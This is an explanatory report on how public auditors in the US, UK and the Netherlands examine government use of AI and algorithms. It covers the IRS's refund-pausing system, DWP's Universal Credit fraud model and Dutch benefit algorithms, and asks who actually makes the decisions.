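Staff cuts made the inventory harder to maintain. The team that governs AI at the IRS said it lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, and it suspended its quality reviews. The research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI. The IRS had not identified which AI skills it needed, and a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing the people who left. Officials also expected the loss of enforcement staff to affect the AI models, because fewer audits produce less data for retraining them.

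GAO made eight recommendations, including a workforce plan and better checks on inventory entries, and the IRS agreed with all of them. By September, the IRS still had not assessed some of its hundreds of AI uses for risk, according to a new report described in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

According to GAO's March report, most of the IRS's tools for tax compliance and fraud give a risk score or recommend an audit or investigation, and an official then decides whether to pursue it. This describes how the tools should work and does not show how often officials reject a recommendation. But GAO also found two fraud-detection uses in which AI makes decisions without human review. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft, and the other pauses tax refunds.

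### What an entry for the refund system could show

The refund system checks tax returns for signs of identity theft and pauses the refund when it finds them. According to IRS officials, an employee then reviews the risk factors and decides whether to issue the refund. Every agency's inventory has the same fields, so a reader can work out what a taxpayer whose refund has not arrived could learn from an entry for this system.

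The taxpayer could learn what problem the system addresses, when the IRS started using it, who supplied it and what kind of data it uses. The description of outputs would matter most. If the IRS wrote that the system pauses refunds, an attentive reader would understand that it acts before any official sees the case, but if it wrote that the system flags returns for review, the reader would probably think an official had decided to hold the refund. Both descriptions would be accurate, and OMB leaves the wording to the agency.

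The high-impact field would be harder to interpret because it has a single answer for two decisions. The system first pauses the refund, based entirely on its own output. An employee then decides whether to release or refuse the refund, and may rely on the system heavily or hardly at all. If the IRS decided that a temporary pause was not significant enough to count as high-impact, it would not have to complete the nine extra fields, so the taxpayer might not learn from the entry whether there was a way to appeal.

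No field would show what the employees do. Suppose the system pauses 100,000 refunds in a year and employees release 60,000 of them. That would be good evidence that employees judge at least some of the cases, but it would also mean that automated decisions delayed 60,000 people's refunds before employees reversed them. If employees released only 1,000, the system might be very accurate, or employees might be approving its decisions without looking closely. An auditor would need to check a sample of the files to find out which. The 60,000 releases would need some checking too, since employees might release refunds simply to clear a backlog.

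The taxpayer might not find the entry in the public inventory, because the IRS can mark a use as sensitive if its entry contains details about tax enforcement. The agency has good reason to keep identity thieves from learning how it detects them. An auditor with access to the internal inventory may then be the only outsider who can find out that a system acts without human involvement.

### Purchases, privacy and an agency with no inventory

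GAO has also used the inventories to choose what to audit. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), its auditors examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. They found the nine civilian cases mainly through public inventories and news reports, though one agency's leaders suggested a recent use that was not in the public inventory. For Defense, the auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

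The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials who managed them. Some agencies had sought AI, while others had received it from suppliers without asking for it. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from its purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. GAO recommended that each agency collect such lessons, and all four agreed. Better records could eventually help auditors too, since their access to suppliers' models depends on such contract terms. GAO picked the 13 purchases to cover a range of circumstances, so the findings do not generalise to all federal purchases.

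In a March 2026 review, GAO found that OMB's own guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, advice and help in winning federal contracts, published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, examined why. SBA had adopted a machine learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, but officials said the agency had believed it had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023. They explained that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

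In 2024 SBA introduced an agency-wide form and compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses. On its web page, *AI inventory* (2024), SBA promised a public version by the end of December, but it did not publish one. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the agency had not documented its decisions and the staff responsible had left. The officials also did not know whether SBA had sent its list to OMB, as the rules required.

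SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to review them, and published its first inventory in March 2026. The inventory listed seven uses and gave each a 2025 operational date, but officials told GAO that all seven were still in early development and did not yet involve end users. GAO recommended written procedures and clear responsibilities for reporting, and SBA agreed.

The fraud system is the most serious omission because it affected businesses applying for emergency loans. For three years, nobody outside SBA could have learned from an inventory that the system existed or whether officials checked its results. GAO's report covered reporting and possible future uses of AI, and does not establish what part officials played in those loan decisions.

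### The tax agency's inspector general

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog inside the executive branch, also audits the IRS and investigates misconduct there. The president appoints its head with the Senate's consent and can dismiss that person after notifying Congress. GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. GAO is therefore better protected from the administration it audits. It can also compare agencies across the government, while TIGTA can follow the IRS closely year after year.

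According to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, TIGTA found in July that the IRS collects unreliable data on its chatbots' performance, which makes it hard for the agency to tell whether they are effective. GAO reports that the IRS counted nearly 25 million sessions with its voice bots and chatbots in the 2025 filing season. A complete inventory entry for one of these bots would not have revealed the unreliable data, because OMB does not ask agencies for performance figures.

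TIGTA (2025), an account of the IRS's management challenges, also includes the inspector general's plan to review how the IRS uses technology in examination and collection. Those divisions choose which taxpayers to audit and how to recover unpaid tax, so the review could gather evidence about who makes those decisions.

### What inventories are good for

Inventories are useful even when they contain errors. Without them, GAO would have had more trouble choosing purchases to examine or measuring how quickly the IRS was adopting AI. Having to report also gives agencies a reason to look for systems they have overlooked. SBA began asking all its offices about AI in 2024, and the IRS added ten existing contracted uses between December 2024 and June 2025. An agency that labels a system high-impact must test it, train its operators and provide a way to appeal. If an agency leaves a field blank because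 it cannot state what benefit it expects from a system, an auditor has good reason to examine that system first.

The totals don't reliably show how much agencies depend on AI. Most of the roughly 40 agencies in the 2025 government-wide inventory listed more uses than the year before, FedScoop reported. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who had analysed the data, told FedScoop she thought the rise probably reflected both more use of AI and better reporting, along with a large increase at NASA. The totals also don't show how many people the systems affect, because a tool for a few analysts and a chatbot that answers millions of taxpayers each count as one entry.

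Agencies also differ widely in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Some of the difference must come from the work they do, since a hospital system makes more decisions about people's safety than a statistics office. Some may come from how strictly they interpret "principal basis". An auditor could test this by comparing systems' recommendations with officials' final decisions for uses that agencies labelled as not high-impact. If officials almost always followed the recommendations, the agency would have to explain why it did not consider them a principal basis for the decisions.

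OMB could make such tests easier by adding two fields to the inventory, one for the official's role and one for the override rate. The description of the role would still be the agency's own. To report the override rate, agencies would have to log each recommendation and what the official did with it, and an auditor could then check the log against the case files.

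## The UK National Audit Office on AI in government

The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) because, in 2023, it had no list comparable to the AI inventories that US agencies must keep. The UK government's public register of algorithms was voluntary, and few bodies used it. The survey gives a broad picture of how much AI the government used and how well it managed that use. The office has learned more about the effects on individuals from its work on the benefits department, where a model picks out claims for officials to check.

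### The 2024 study

In autumn 2023 the NAO surveyed 89 government bodies, of which 87 replied. The survey covered the main departments and most of the larger arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that ministers do not run directly. Auditors also interviewed officials and technology specialists, reviewed documents and carried out case studies.

Thirty-two of the 87 bodies, or 37%, had at least one AI system in full use. They reported 74 uses in total, typically one or two each. Sixty-one bodies were piloting or planning AI, including 29 that already used some.

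The auditors counted only machine learning. They left out simple rules-based automation, AI built into other software by default, and public chatbots that staff used on their own initiative. Like the US inventories, the survey could therefore miss departments that use fixed rules to refuse claims automatically.

Of the 32 bodies with AI in use, 21 said they used it to support operational decisions, the most common purpose. Nineteen used it for research or monitoring, 19 for internal processes and only six to serve the public directly. HM Land Registry, for example, had a tool that compares application forms with other registration documents and finds the differences for caseworkers. HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, had a digital assistant that passes people to an adviser if it cannot help them. Natural England, which advises the government on the environment, used satellite images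 and field records to map habitats without surveying the whole country. Some systems that bodies were piloting or planning dealt more directly with individual cases, such as facial recognition to catch people who sit a test for someone else, and models that recommend whether a case needs checks by a third party.

In its survey, the NAO asked what each use of AI was for, but none of the questions printed in the report covers what part the AI plays in a decision. Twenty-one bodies chose the option covering "prioritisation, eligibility, and enforcement". That option would include both a model that ranks claims for a caseworker to read and one whose refusals a caseworker approves in bulk. The answers suggest that about two-thirds of the bodies with AI used it in connection with operational decisions, but they do not show how many of those decisions officials still made.

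### Strategy, responsibility and skills

The NAO examined whether the government was equipped to adopt AI and found that it mostly was not. It did not ask whether the government should want more AI, because it may not question the merits of a policy. A 2021 national strategy had called on the public sector to set an example in using AI safely and ethically, but this aim had no implementation plan or measures of progress. The group overseeing the strategy's delivery disbanded in March 2022. By early 2024 the government had drafted a new strategy for the public sector, but the draft did not say whether the Cabinet Office or the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for carrying it out. The Cabinet Office's digital unit had estimated that AI could automate almost a third of civil servants' tasks, but had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would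 cost.

Individual bodies were also at an early stage. Only 21% had an AI strategy, though a further 61% planned one. Of the 32 bodies using AI, 24 always or usually named someone responsible for each use, but 15 kept no register of it. Those 15 may have overlooked some uses in the survey, so the true total was probably higher than 74.

The most common obstacles were difficulty recruiting or keeping people with AI skills and a lack of funding, each of which affected 70% of bodies. Contractors, agency workers and temporary staff made up roughly a third of the civil service's digital and data workforce. Sixty-two percent of bodies lacked good enough data, and much of their data sits in outdated computer systems. Bodies had developed 29 of the 74 AI uses with commercial suppliers or other partners and bought five off the shelf, so an auditor who wanted to test these systems might first have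 to negotiate access.

### What is known about AI use since then

In the 2024 study, government had barely begun to use language models. Between 35 and 45 of the bodies were piloting or planning generative AI. According to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), many departments have since rolled out Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software to draft emails and summarise reports. The 2023 survey excluded AI that came with existing software by default, so asking the same questions today might miss much of the AI that officials use.

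The government has no newer total to compare with the 74. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government and what level of human oversight applied to AI-assisted decisions. The minister, Murray (2026), replied in *Government Departments* that departments were deploying a growing number of tools but that no single reporting mechanism counted them all. Murray did not specify a level of human oversight but referred to the government's guidance on responsible AI.

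### The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry

The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) started from the NAO's study. The committee questioned senior officials from DSIT and the Cabinet Office and took written evidence from suppliers, academics and charities. By then the government had moved its central digital teams into DSIT. The Cabinet Office felt this had largely dealt with the NAO's criticism of divided responsibility, but the committee wanted more evidence.

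It also had newer figures on the other problems. DSIT estimated that 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024. Of the 72 that posed the highest risk, 21 still had no funding for repair or replacement. The civil service failed to fill about half of the digital and data jobs it advertised in 2024. Its technical architects, who design computer systems, earned about £30,000 a year less than those in the private sector. In a July 2026 letter to the committee, DSIT's top official, Mian (2026), wrote that digital specialists should rise from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030, but that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills.

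The committee asked how people could challenge AI-assisted decisions, which was the closest it came to asking who decides. DSIT replied that the Data (Use and Access) Bill provided ways to challenge automated decisions and seek redress. But the safeguards that Parliament later passed do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so DSIT's answer did not cover many of the decisions the committee had asked about.

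### The public register

The UK's public register consists of records that follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template first published in 2021. In each record, a public body explains what an algorithmic tool does, why the body uses it and how it affects decisions. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. These can include statistical models and other complex algorithms as well as AI.

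For years, public bodies mostly ignored the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In the NAO's survey, eight of the 32 bodies using AI said they always or usually complied with it, and 12 said they never did. The government announced in February 2024 that it would make the standard mandatory for departments. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, and PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that 18 of those came from central government. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, and asked DSIT to report on departments' compliance within six months.

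The register has grown quickly since. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. In 2026 *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, put the total at 125. The highest count so far is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, for which a private firm collected every published record.

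The register's completeness is harder to judge. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. The service calls this a full picture of how central government services use algorithms, but the exercise left out arm's-length bodies and could not include tools departments adopted or discovered after March. No law requires departments to publish the records. Murray explained that the government enforces the standard through spending approval, so a team must promise to publish a record before it receives money for a tool. A team that can pay for a tool from its existing budget may never face that check.

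A record can be more useful to a claimant than an entry in a US inventory because the template covers how the tool affects decisions, although the public body still writes the description itself.

### How a financial audit reached an algorithm

The NAO came to the best-documented of these tools through its annual audit of the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which spent £311.2 billion on benefits and the State Pension in 2025-26. Legislation sets who is entitled to each benefit and how much they receive, so a payment of the wrong amount is not what parliament intended, and auditors call it irregular. DWP estimated from samples of claims that it overpaid about £9.9 billion that year. In the NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, qualified his opinion on the accounts because of fraud and error in benefits other than the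 State Pension. This means he could not confirm that DWP had spent all the money as parliament intended. It was the 38th year in which the accounts were qualified for this reason.

The National Audit Office also examines what the department is doing about the errors it reports every year. Its *Report on Accounts* (2023) describes £895 million of extra funding over three years to tackle fraud and error. About half was for detailed reviews of existing claims, and some of the rest was for machine learning.

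DWP's main model deals with advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. New claimants can ask for part of their first payment early. DWP attracted large-scale fraud when it began taking these requests online. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the NAO reported in 2020 that there had been 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

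DWP then trained a model on data about past claimants and earlier fraud referrals, as UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* explains. The model assesses the risk of each request before DWP pays it. An employee reviews the riskiest requests and can reject them.

This is decision support, since an official decides each request that the model flags. But the model determines which requests an official sees, and an honest claimant whose request it flags will probably wait longer for money they may need for rent or food, even if the official approves the request.

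Civil Service World reports that employees rejected about 7,000 requests. To judge how carefully employees reviewed the flagged requests, an auditor would need to know how many they approved and read some of the files, as with the tax refunds that the IRS pauses.

### Tests for unfair effects

The NAO's fairness warnings concern how the model selects claims, which can be unfair even if caseworkers judge every flagged claim well. Suppose older and younger claimants make false requests equally often, but the model flags older people twice as often. Honest older claimants will then be more likely to have to wait than honest younger ones. If DWP retrains the model on the fraud that caseworkers find, the results will seem to confirm that older people are riskier, much as the tax model's data reflected where inspectors had looked.

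DWP learned about such effects slowly. When the audit report on the 2021-22 accounts revealed the model, DWP had said only that it intended to monitor it for unintended bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*.

By July 2023 DWP had also piloted four similar models, for risks related to claimants' housing, savings, self-employment and whether they live with someone. Tech Monitor reports that the NAO warned of an "inherent risk" that the algorithms would select too many claims from vulnerable people or from groups that equality law protects. DWP had by then tested for different effects by age, sex and pregnancy. The results were largely inconclusive, but some models showed signs of bias toward older claimants. The NAO's *FOI 1637* (2024) contains a request in which a member of the public quoted these findings and asked for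 the full results.

In early 2024 a minister gave parliament a more reassuring answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces. The minister said that DWP had assessed all its fraud models for bias and found no areas of concern, and promised to publish the results that summer. However, the Public Accounts Committee later concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP then agreed to publish its analysis of bias.

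DWP released detailed information on its fairness tests in July 2025, for the first time according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The tests showed that the advances model referred older claimants and people from outside the UK disproportionately often, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. This does not prove that the model is unfair, because groups may differ in how often they make false requests. An auditor could compare the share of flagged requests in each group that turned out to be genuine. If that share were much higher for older claimants than for others, the model would be delaying their requests without good reason.

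Getting from a promise of monitoring to a published result took about three years and pressure from auditors, MPs and campaigners. The annual audit helped because the NAO returned to the same department each year.

### What the model achieved

The NAO returned to the subject in October 2025 with a value-for-money study, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. DWP still had only one machine learning model in regular use, with four others in development and testing. The advances model had saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, while DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024-25. DWP's detailed reviews of Universal Credit claims saved £581 million over three years, more than a hundred times as much as the model.

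The model seems to find fraud more efficiently than manual sampling. Government Transformation reports that it is three times as effective at identifying risky claims. If manual sampling found ten bad requests in every 100, the model would find 30, but the other 70 people would still have their requests delayed unnecessarily. Reviews of existing claims also burden people whose claims are correct, since DWP found errors in only 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024-25.

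The audit report on the 2025-26 accounts has no section on machine learning. It covers how DWP estimates fraud and error, how large they are and how Davies will assess them in future. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending on the benefit to 8.5%. The report attributes the fall mostly to less fraud over earnings, such as self-employed people declaring too little income.

Financial audits can reveal fraud models like this one, but they are less suited to finding people whom a system wrongly refused. DWP's samples detect some underpayments, but they would probably not record an error for someone who was refused an advance and later received the full benefit.

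### The 2026 guide and strategy

In May 2026 the NAO published its good practice guide for the committees that oversee audit and risk inside public bodies. These committees can question managers while a system is still being planned, long before an outside auditor examines it. The guide suggests questions they can ask about subjects such as strategy, data, security, pilots and staff.

The guide is more cautious about savings than the government's early estimates. AI can speed up single tasks, but the guide warns that small time savings rarely add up to large savings for an organisation, partly because work still has to wait for approvals and human judgement. A department could remove that wait by letting officials approve cases faster, which might produce the savings but would mean officials exercised less judgement.

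The guide lists human oversight of automated decisions as one of five examples of guardrails, along with bias testing and clear accountability. It does not explain what good oversight involves, and none of its suggested questions is about who takes a decision or how often officials change a system's output. The closest is about whether the organisation is identifying and reducing the risk of relying too much on automation. A committee could follow this up by asking for the override rate, but the guide does not suggest doing so.

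*The NAO's AI Strategy*, published by the National Audit Office (NAO) in August 2026, covers both the office's own use of AI and its audits of other bodies' AI systems. The commitments on human oversight concern the office's own use. In its audits, the NAO will keep people responsible for judgements and use AI to support them.

The strategy sets out stages for the NAO's audits of government AI that run beyond 2035. In 2026-27 the NAO plans a small number of case studies to test whether AI supports value, quality and fairness. From 2027 to 2029 it intends to consider AI routinely wherever it affects services, financial management or major programmes, with consistent methods for assessing governance, risks and controls. Only the stage from 2030 to 2035 mentions established methods for assessing AI-enabled decisions. This timetable is slow for a technology that departments are adopting now,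 although the NAO already has the catalogue of audit questions that it wrote with other European offices.

Financial auditors will examine the quality of data, the testing of models and how public bodies use AI in processes that affect the accounts, as well as the usual IT controls. Value-for-money auditors will ask whether AI improves results, how public bodies manage bias and who is accountable. They will also consider whether public bodies are missing opportunities because their data or systems are too poor for AI.

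The strategy promises "robust, independent assurance where AI is material to public spending and service delivery". The scope of that assurance will depend on what the office treats as material. In DWP's accounts, Davies regarded £620 million of wrong State Pension payments as immaterial, because the State Pension costs £145.8 billion a year. By that standard, a model that saved £4.4 million would be immaterial to spending. It could still be material to service delivery, because it helps determine who gets an advance while waiting for a first payment.

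## Three Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked what part AI played in decisions, a question that Britain's National Audit Office did not include in its survey. In the first of the Dutch court's three studies of government algorithms, in 2021, ministries reported which of their algorithms made decisions automatically. For the second, in 2022, auditors examined nine systems and found that four settled some cases without an official. The third, in 2024, covered far more systems but left out programs that follow fixed rules, even though such programs can decide benefit claims on their own.

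### The benefits scandal

The studies followed a childcare benefits scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Algorithms were central to picking out the suspects, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Amnesty International concluded that the tax office's risk profiles had led to discrimination and racial profiling, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

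The court's second study, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), describes a model that the tax authority's benefits department used from April 2013 to July 2020. The model ranked applications by their risk of error, and staff manually checked as many of the riskiest as they had time for. The model took applicants' nationality into account, which the data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. It did not refuse applications itself, but the manual checks did not stop the discrimination.

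### What ministries reported in 2021

The Netherlands Court of Audit began its first study in early 2020. That February, judges ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system that compared data from different public bodies to detect fraud, violated citizens' privacy. Members of parliament were also worried about discrimination, but nobody had an overview of the algorithms the government used.

For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry to report its most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms. Predictive algorithms estimate what will happen, such as how many people will ring a call centre. Prescriptive algorithms work out what to do, such as whether to award a grant. The court wanted only algorithms with a substantial impact on the government's behaviour or on decisions about particular cases, citizens or businesses. Its questionnaire had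 space for ten algorithms, though this number was only a guide.

Of the algorithms that ministries listed, 29 made automated decisions and 57 did not. About half of the algorithms automated office work or applied simple legislation. About a quarter helped run operations, and another quarter chose cases for closer inspection. The foreign ministry, for example, used an algorithm to sort visa applications into straightforward and complex ones before an official checked them.

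The court acknowledged that the list was incomplete. Ministries chose what to report, and almost none kept a central list of their algorithms. They also disagreed about what counted as an algorithm. The auditors explored some answers in interviews but did not check whether the lists were complete. The figures therefore cannot show what share of the government's algorithms make automated decisions. Like the totals in the US inventories, they count systems, not the cases those systems handle.

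The court concluded that only algorithms performing simple administrative tasks made automated decisions, and that these had "no effect on private citizens". Its main example was software that sends letters confirming receipt of a message. Elsewhere it more cautiously described the effect as limited or not substantial.

One of the court's examples contradicts the stronger wording. The Cultural Heritage Agency used if-then rules to decide, without human intervention, whether owners of listed homes were entitled to a grant. An owner who needs the money for a new roof would certainly notice the decision. The court considered such algorithms low-risk because simple rules seldom go wrong and auditors can easily check them. That is a reasonable view of how likely an error is, but it leaves out how much the decision matters to the owner.

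### The human in the loop

The summary of the 2021 report states that "there is always a 'human in the loop'". This refers to how algorithms learn. The court found some that learned from data, but people always took part in the learning process. The statement does not mean that an official approves every decision, since the 29 automated algorithms rule that out. A data scientist who approves each new version of a fraud model is a human in the loop in the report's sense, even if no official ever sees the cases it scores. The UK regulator's draft guidance would not count such work as human involvement in a decision.

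The auditors tested three algorithms in practice: a decision tree that recommended which citizens' applications needed extra checks, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controlled access to a site or building. They found that all three supported staff and made no automated decisions. The court wanted to try out its audit method, so it generalised its findings and gave no verdict on any single algorithm.

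Unusually, one of the three algorithms flagged applications as problematic without showing assessors what the problem was. The agency withheld this information so that assessors would make their own checks instead of simply adopting the algorithm's reasoning. This is a direct attempt to reduce automation bias, but an assessor who finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the algorithm was mistaken or the assessor missed something. The court gives no figures on how often assessors disagreed with the algorithm, so it is unclear whether the design worked.

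To comply with privacy law, the operators of one algorithm did not keep the data it had processed, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether it had treated people fairly. Deleting data this way could also make it impossible to reconstruct what an official saw before deciding a case.

### The audit framework

The court, which also helped write the joint European catalogue, built its own framework for all kinds of algorithm, from simple decision trees to machine learning. It drew on existing standards and laws, and linked each risk to a question that an auditor can put to an agency. The framework has five perspectives:

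- **Governance and accountability** covers the algorithm's purpose, who is responsible for it, and agreements with suppliers.
- **Model and data** covers how developers built and tested the algorithm, whether the data are representative, and whether anyone monitors the output.
- **Privacy** covers compliance with the GDPR, including its limits on automated decisions.
- **IT general controls** cover access rights, passwords, changes to the code and back-ups.
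- **Ethics** runs through the other four and has no questions of its own.

The ethics perspective has four themes: respect for human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and explainability. The human autonomy theme has one principle, that the algorithm's decisions "are open to human checks". Only one of the framework's more than 60 questions refers to this principle. For that question, auditors ask whether an algorithm that makes automated decisions complies with the relevant law, because of the risk that such decisions are unlawful or that nobody can intervene.

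An agency could satisfy the principle by letting people appeal to an official after an automated refusal. If an official formally takes the decision, the question does not apply. Before they start, auditors ask whether the algorithm supports human decisions or acts automatically, but they record the agency's arrangement without testing it. The court warns in its report that an algorithm's recommendation may influence the official who receives it, but the framework has no question about how often officials follow recommendations or how long they spend on a case.

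The State Secretary for the Interior, who coordinated government IT, accepted the court's conclusions in December 2020 and promised to help turn the framework into practical quality requirements. He also wanted to allow for differences between ministries, and thought that generalising from three algorithms had drawn attention away from good practice elsewhere. The court replied that it agreed experiments were useful, but that they should not come at the expense of citizens' rights. It had also recommended that the government tell citizens which algorithms it used and how they worked.

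### The nine algorithms

For the 2022 study, the auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. They chose algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. The results therefore do not represent the government's algorithms as a whole.

The organisations had to explain and document how they limited each risk. At least two auditors judged whether each safeguard was effective, and the team then compared its judgements across all nine algorithms. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the most important points. Three passed and six failed.

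| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Decides some cases automatically | Met all basic requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Assesses housing benefit applications | Yes | No |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Yes | No |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses' applications for pandemic aid | Yes | No |
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Yes | Yes |
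| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to drivers' addresses | No | Yes |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to social assistance payments to check | No | Yes |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No | No |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No |
| Migration directorate of the justice ministry | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | No |

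The four algorithms that made automated decisions worked in a similar way. They approved applications that met every condition and passed the rest to an official. All four were technically simple. The two complex algorithms, for crime prediction and passport photographs, only supported staff, so an audit limited to advanced AI would have missed every automated decision in the sample.

An organisation passed if it had the necessary safeguards around its algorithm, so a pass does not show that the algorithm's decisions were correct or that officials carefully reviewed the cases it did not decide. The driver testing office passed, for example, but the audit does not establish how its staff judged the applicants whom the algorithm could not approve.

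### A housing benefit claim

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) illustrates the housing benefit system with the example of Sandra, a tenant who has just moved and applies for help with her rent. The government's Algorithm Register lists the information the system needs, including the rent and service charges, the type of housing, and the estimated income and assets of everyone in the household. The system also checks that the applicant lives in the Netherlands and is a Dutch citizen or has a residence permit.

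If Sandra meets all the conditions, the system pays her automatically. If she doesn't, or if something is unclear, an official reviews her application and decides whether she gets the money, which can take longer.

This arrangement protects Sandra from an automatic refusal, but the system could still approve her claim by mistake or pay the wrong amount. If it relied on an income estimate that was too low, it would pay her too much without any official having looked at the claim, and she might later have to repay money she had already spent on rent.

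The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the benefits department's automated rules calculated €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households. That total also covers healthcare, child and childcare benefits, whose rules the court did not audit.

The court's 2021 statement that automated decisions had no effect on citizens was therefore too broad. In 2022 it said the four systems directly affected citizens or businesses. In 2021 it had relied on what ministries reported and had treated simple tasks as harmless, although a task that may be simple for a computer, such as deciding whether a tenant can afford her rent, can matter a great deal to the person concerned.

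### What officials did with pandemic aid

The auditors studied one of the nine systems more closely to learn how officials used its output. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used this system, a risk model, to assess applications from businesses that had lost revenue in the pandemic and needed help with their fixed costs. The model compared each application with other government data, such as tax returns. If the amount was low and nothing suggested abuse, the model approved the application, and the business received the money within five days.

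High-risk, incomplete or complex applications went to an official, along with the model's advice on what to check, such as contradictory figures. The official reviewed the whole application, could ask for more information, and approved or refused it. The model never refused an application by itself. Applications from businesses that had previously misused the scheme always went to an official.

The court titled this part of its report "Limited role for officials" because most businesses got their money quickly and officials saw only the cases the model passed on. The advice could help an official understand a case sooner, but it could also draw attention to the points the model had flagged and away from others. The agency in the 2021 study had tried to avoid this by giving its assessors no reasons.

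For this part of the study, the auditors relied on interviews and documents about the process, which describe the procedure well but cannot show how carefully officials followed it. The court does not report what share of applications the model approved or how often officials approved the ones it had flagged. The agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded. As a result, the court wrote, nobody could tell whether the agency had approved and refused the right applications.

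### Failures of access, bias and outsourcing

All six organisations that failed had weak IT controls. They did not know who could change the algorithm, or whether access to it and its data was limited to staff who needed it. This was the main reason the housing benefit, state pension and pandemic aid systems failed. Weak access control is an old problem in government IT, but it is more serious when a program decides cases. An employee who alters the program instead of a single claim may change thousands of decisions, and no official will review the automatic approvals before they take effect.

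Some organisations also assumed that a program had processed every case correctly if it produced no error messages. The court warned that people can drop out of the process without anyone noticing. To find them, an organisation has to compare the cases that went into the program with those that came out.

Most organisations did not check for bias. The police predicted crime from historical data, so the system could repeat the pattern of past patrols. Six of the nine organisations did not use nationality or similar characteristics in their algorithms. Bias is still possible because other information can stand in for ethnicity, and the court could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged particular groups.

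Outsourcing caused the clearest loss of control. The National Office for Identity Data had hired a supplier to develop and run the algorithm that checks passport photographs, but the contract did not clearly specify how the algorithm should work. The office did not know which characteristics the algorithm used and could not verify that it still worked as intended, so it might not find out if the algorithm rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often. The migration directorate had also outsourced its algorithm without recording who was responsible for what.

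The court did not conclude that the government should use fewer algorithms. When the benefits department switched off the risk model from the childcare scandal, it needed more people to check applications. The Social Insurance Bank tested a model to detect misuse of personal care budgets, with promising results, but the health minister halted it because using it nationally would have required changing the law. Staff then had to do more of the checking by hand.

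### The response in 2022

The State Secretary for Digitalisation responded to the findings by asking the organisations' chief information officers and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms. They replied that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being, so the algorithms stayed in use while the organisations worked on the problems. The answer came quickly, but it came from officials in the organisations the court had just criticised.

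Several organisations did not fully accept the Netherlands Court of Audit's conclusions. The court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying" and wanted the responsible minister to make both organisations address the risks. In a later debate, a member of the Tweede Kamer cited the weak access controls in a motion on access to government data.

### The 433 systems of 2024

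The third study, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (October 2024), had a wider scope and a lighter method. The court asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using and those they had experimented with in the previous five years, and all 70 replied. This was a focus investigation, a short type of study in which the court reports facts and makes no recommendations. The auditors followed up on blank fields and interviewed 11 of the organisations, but did not verify the answers.

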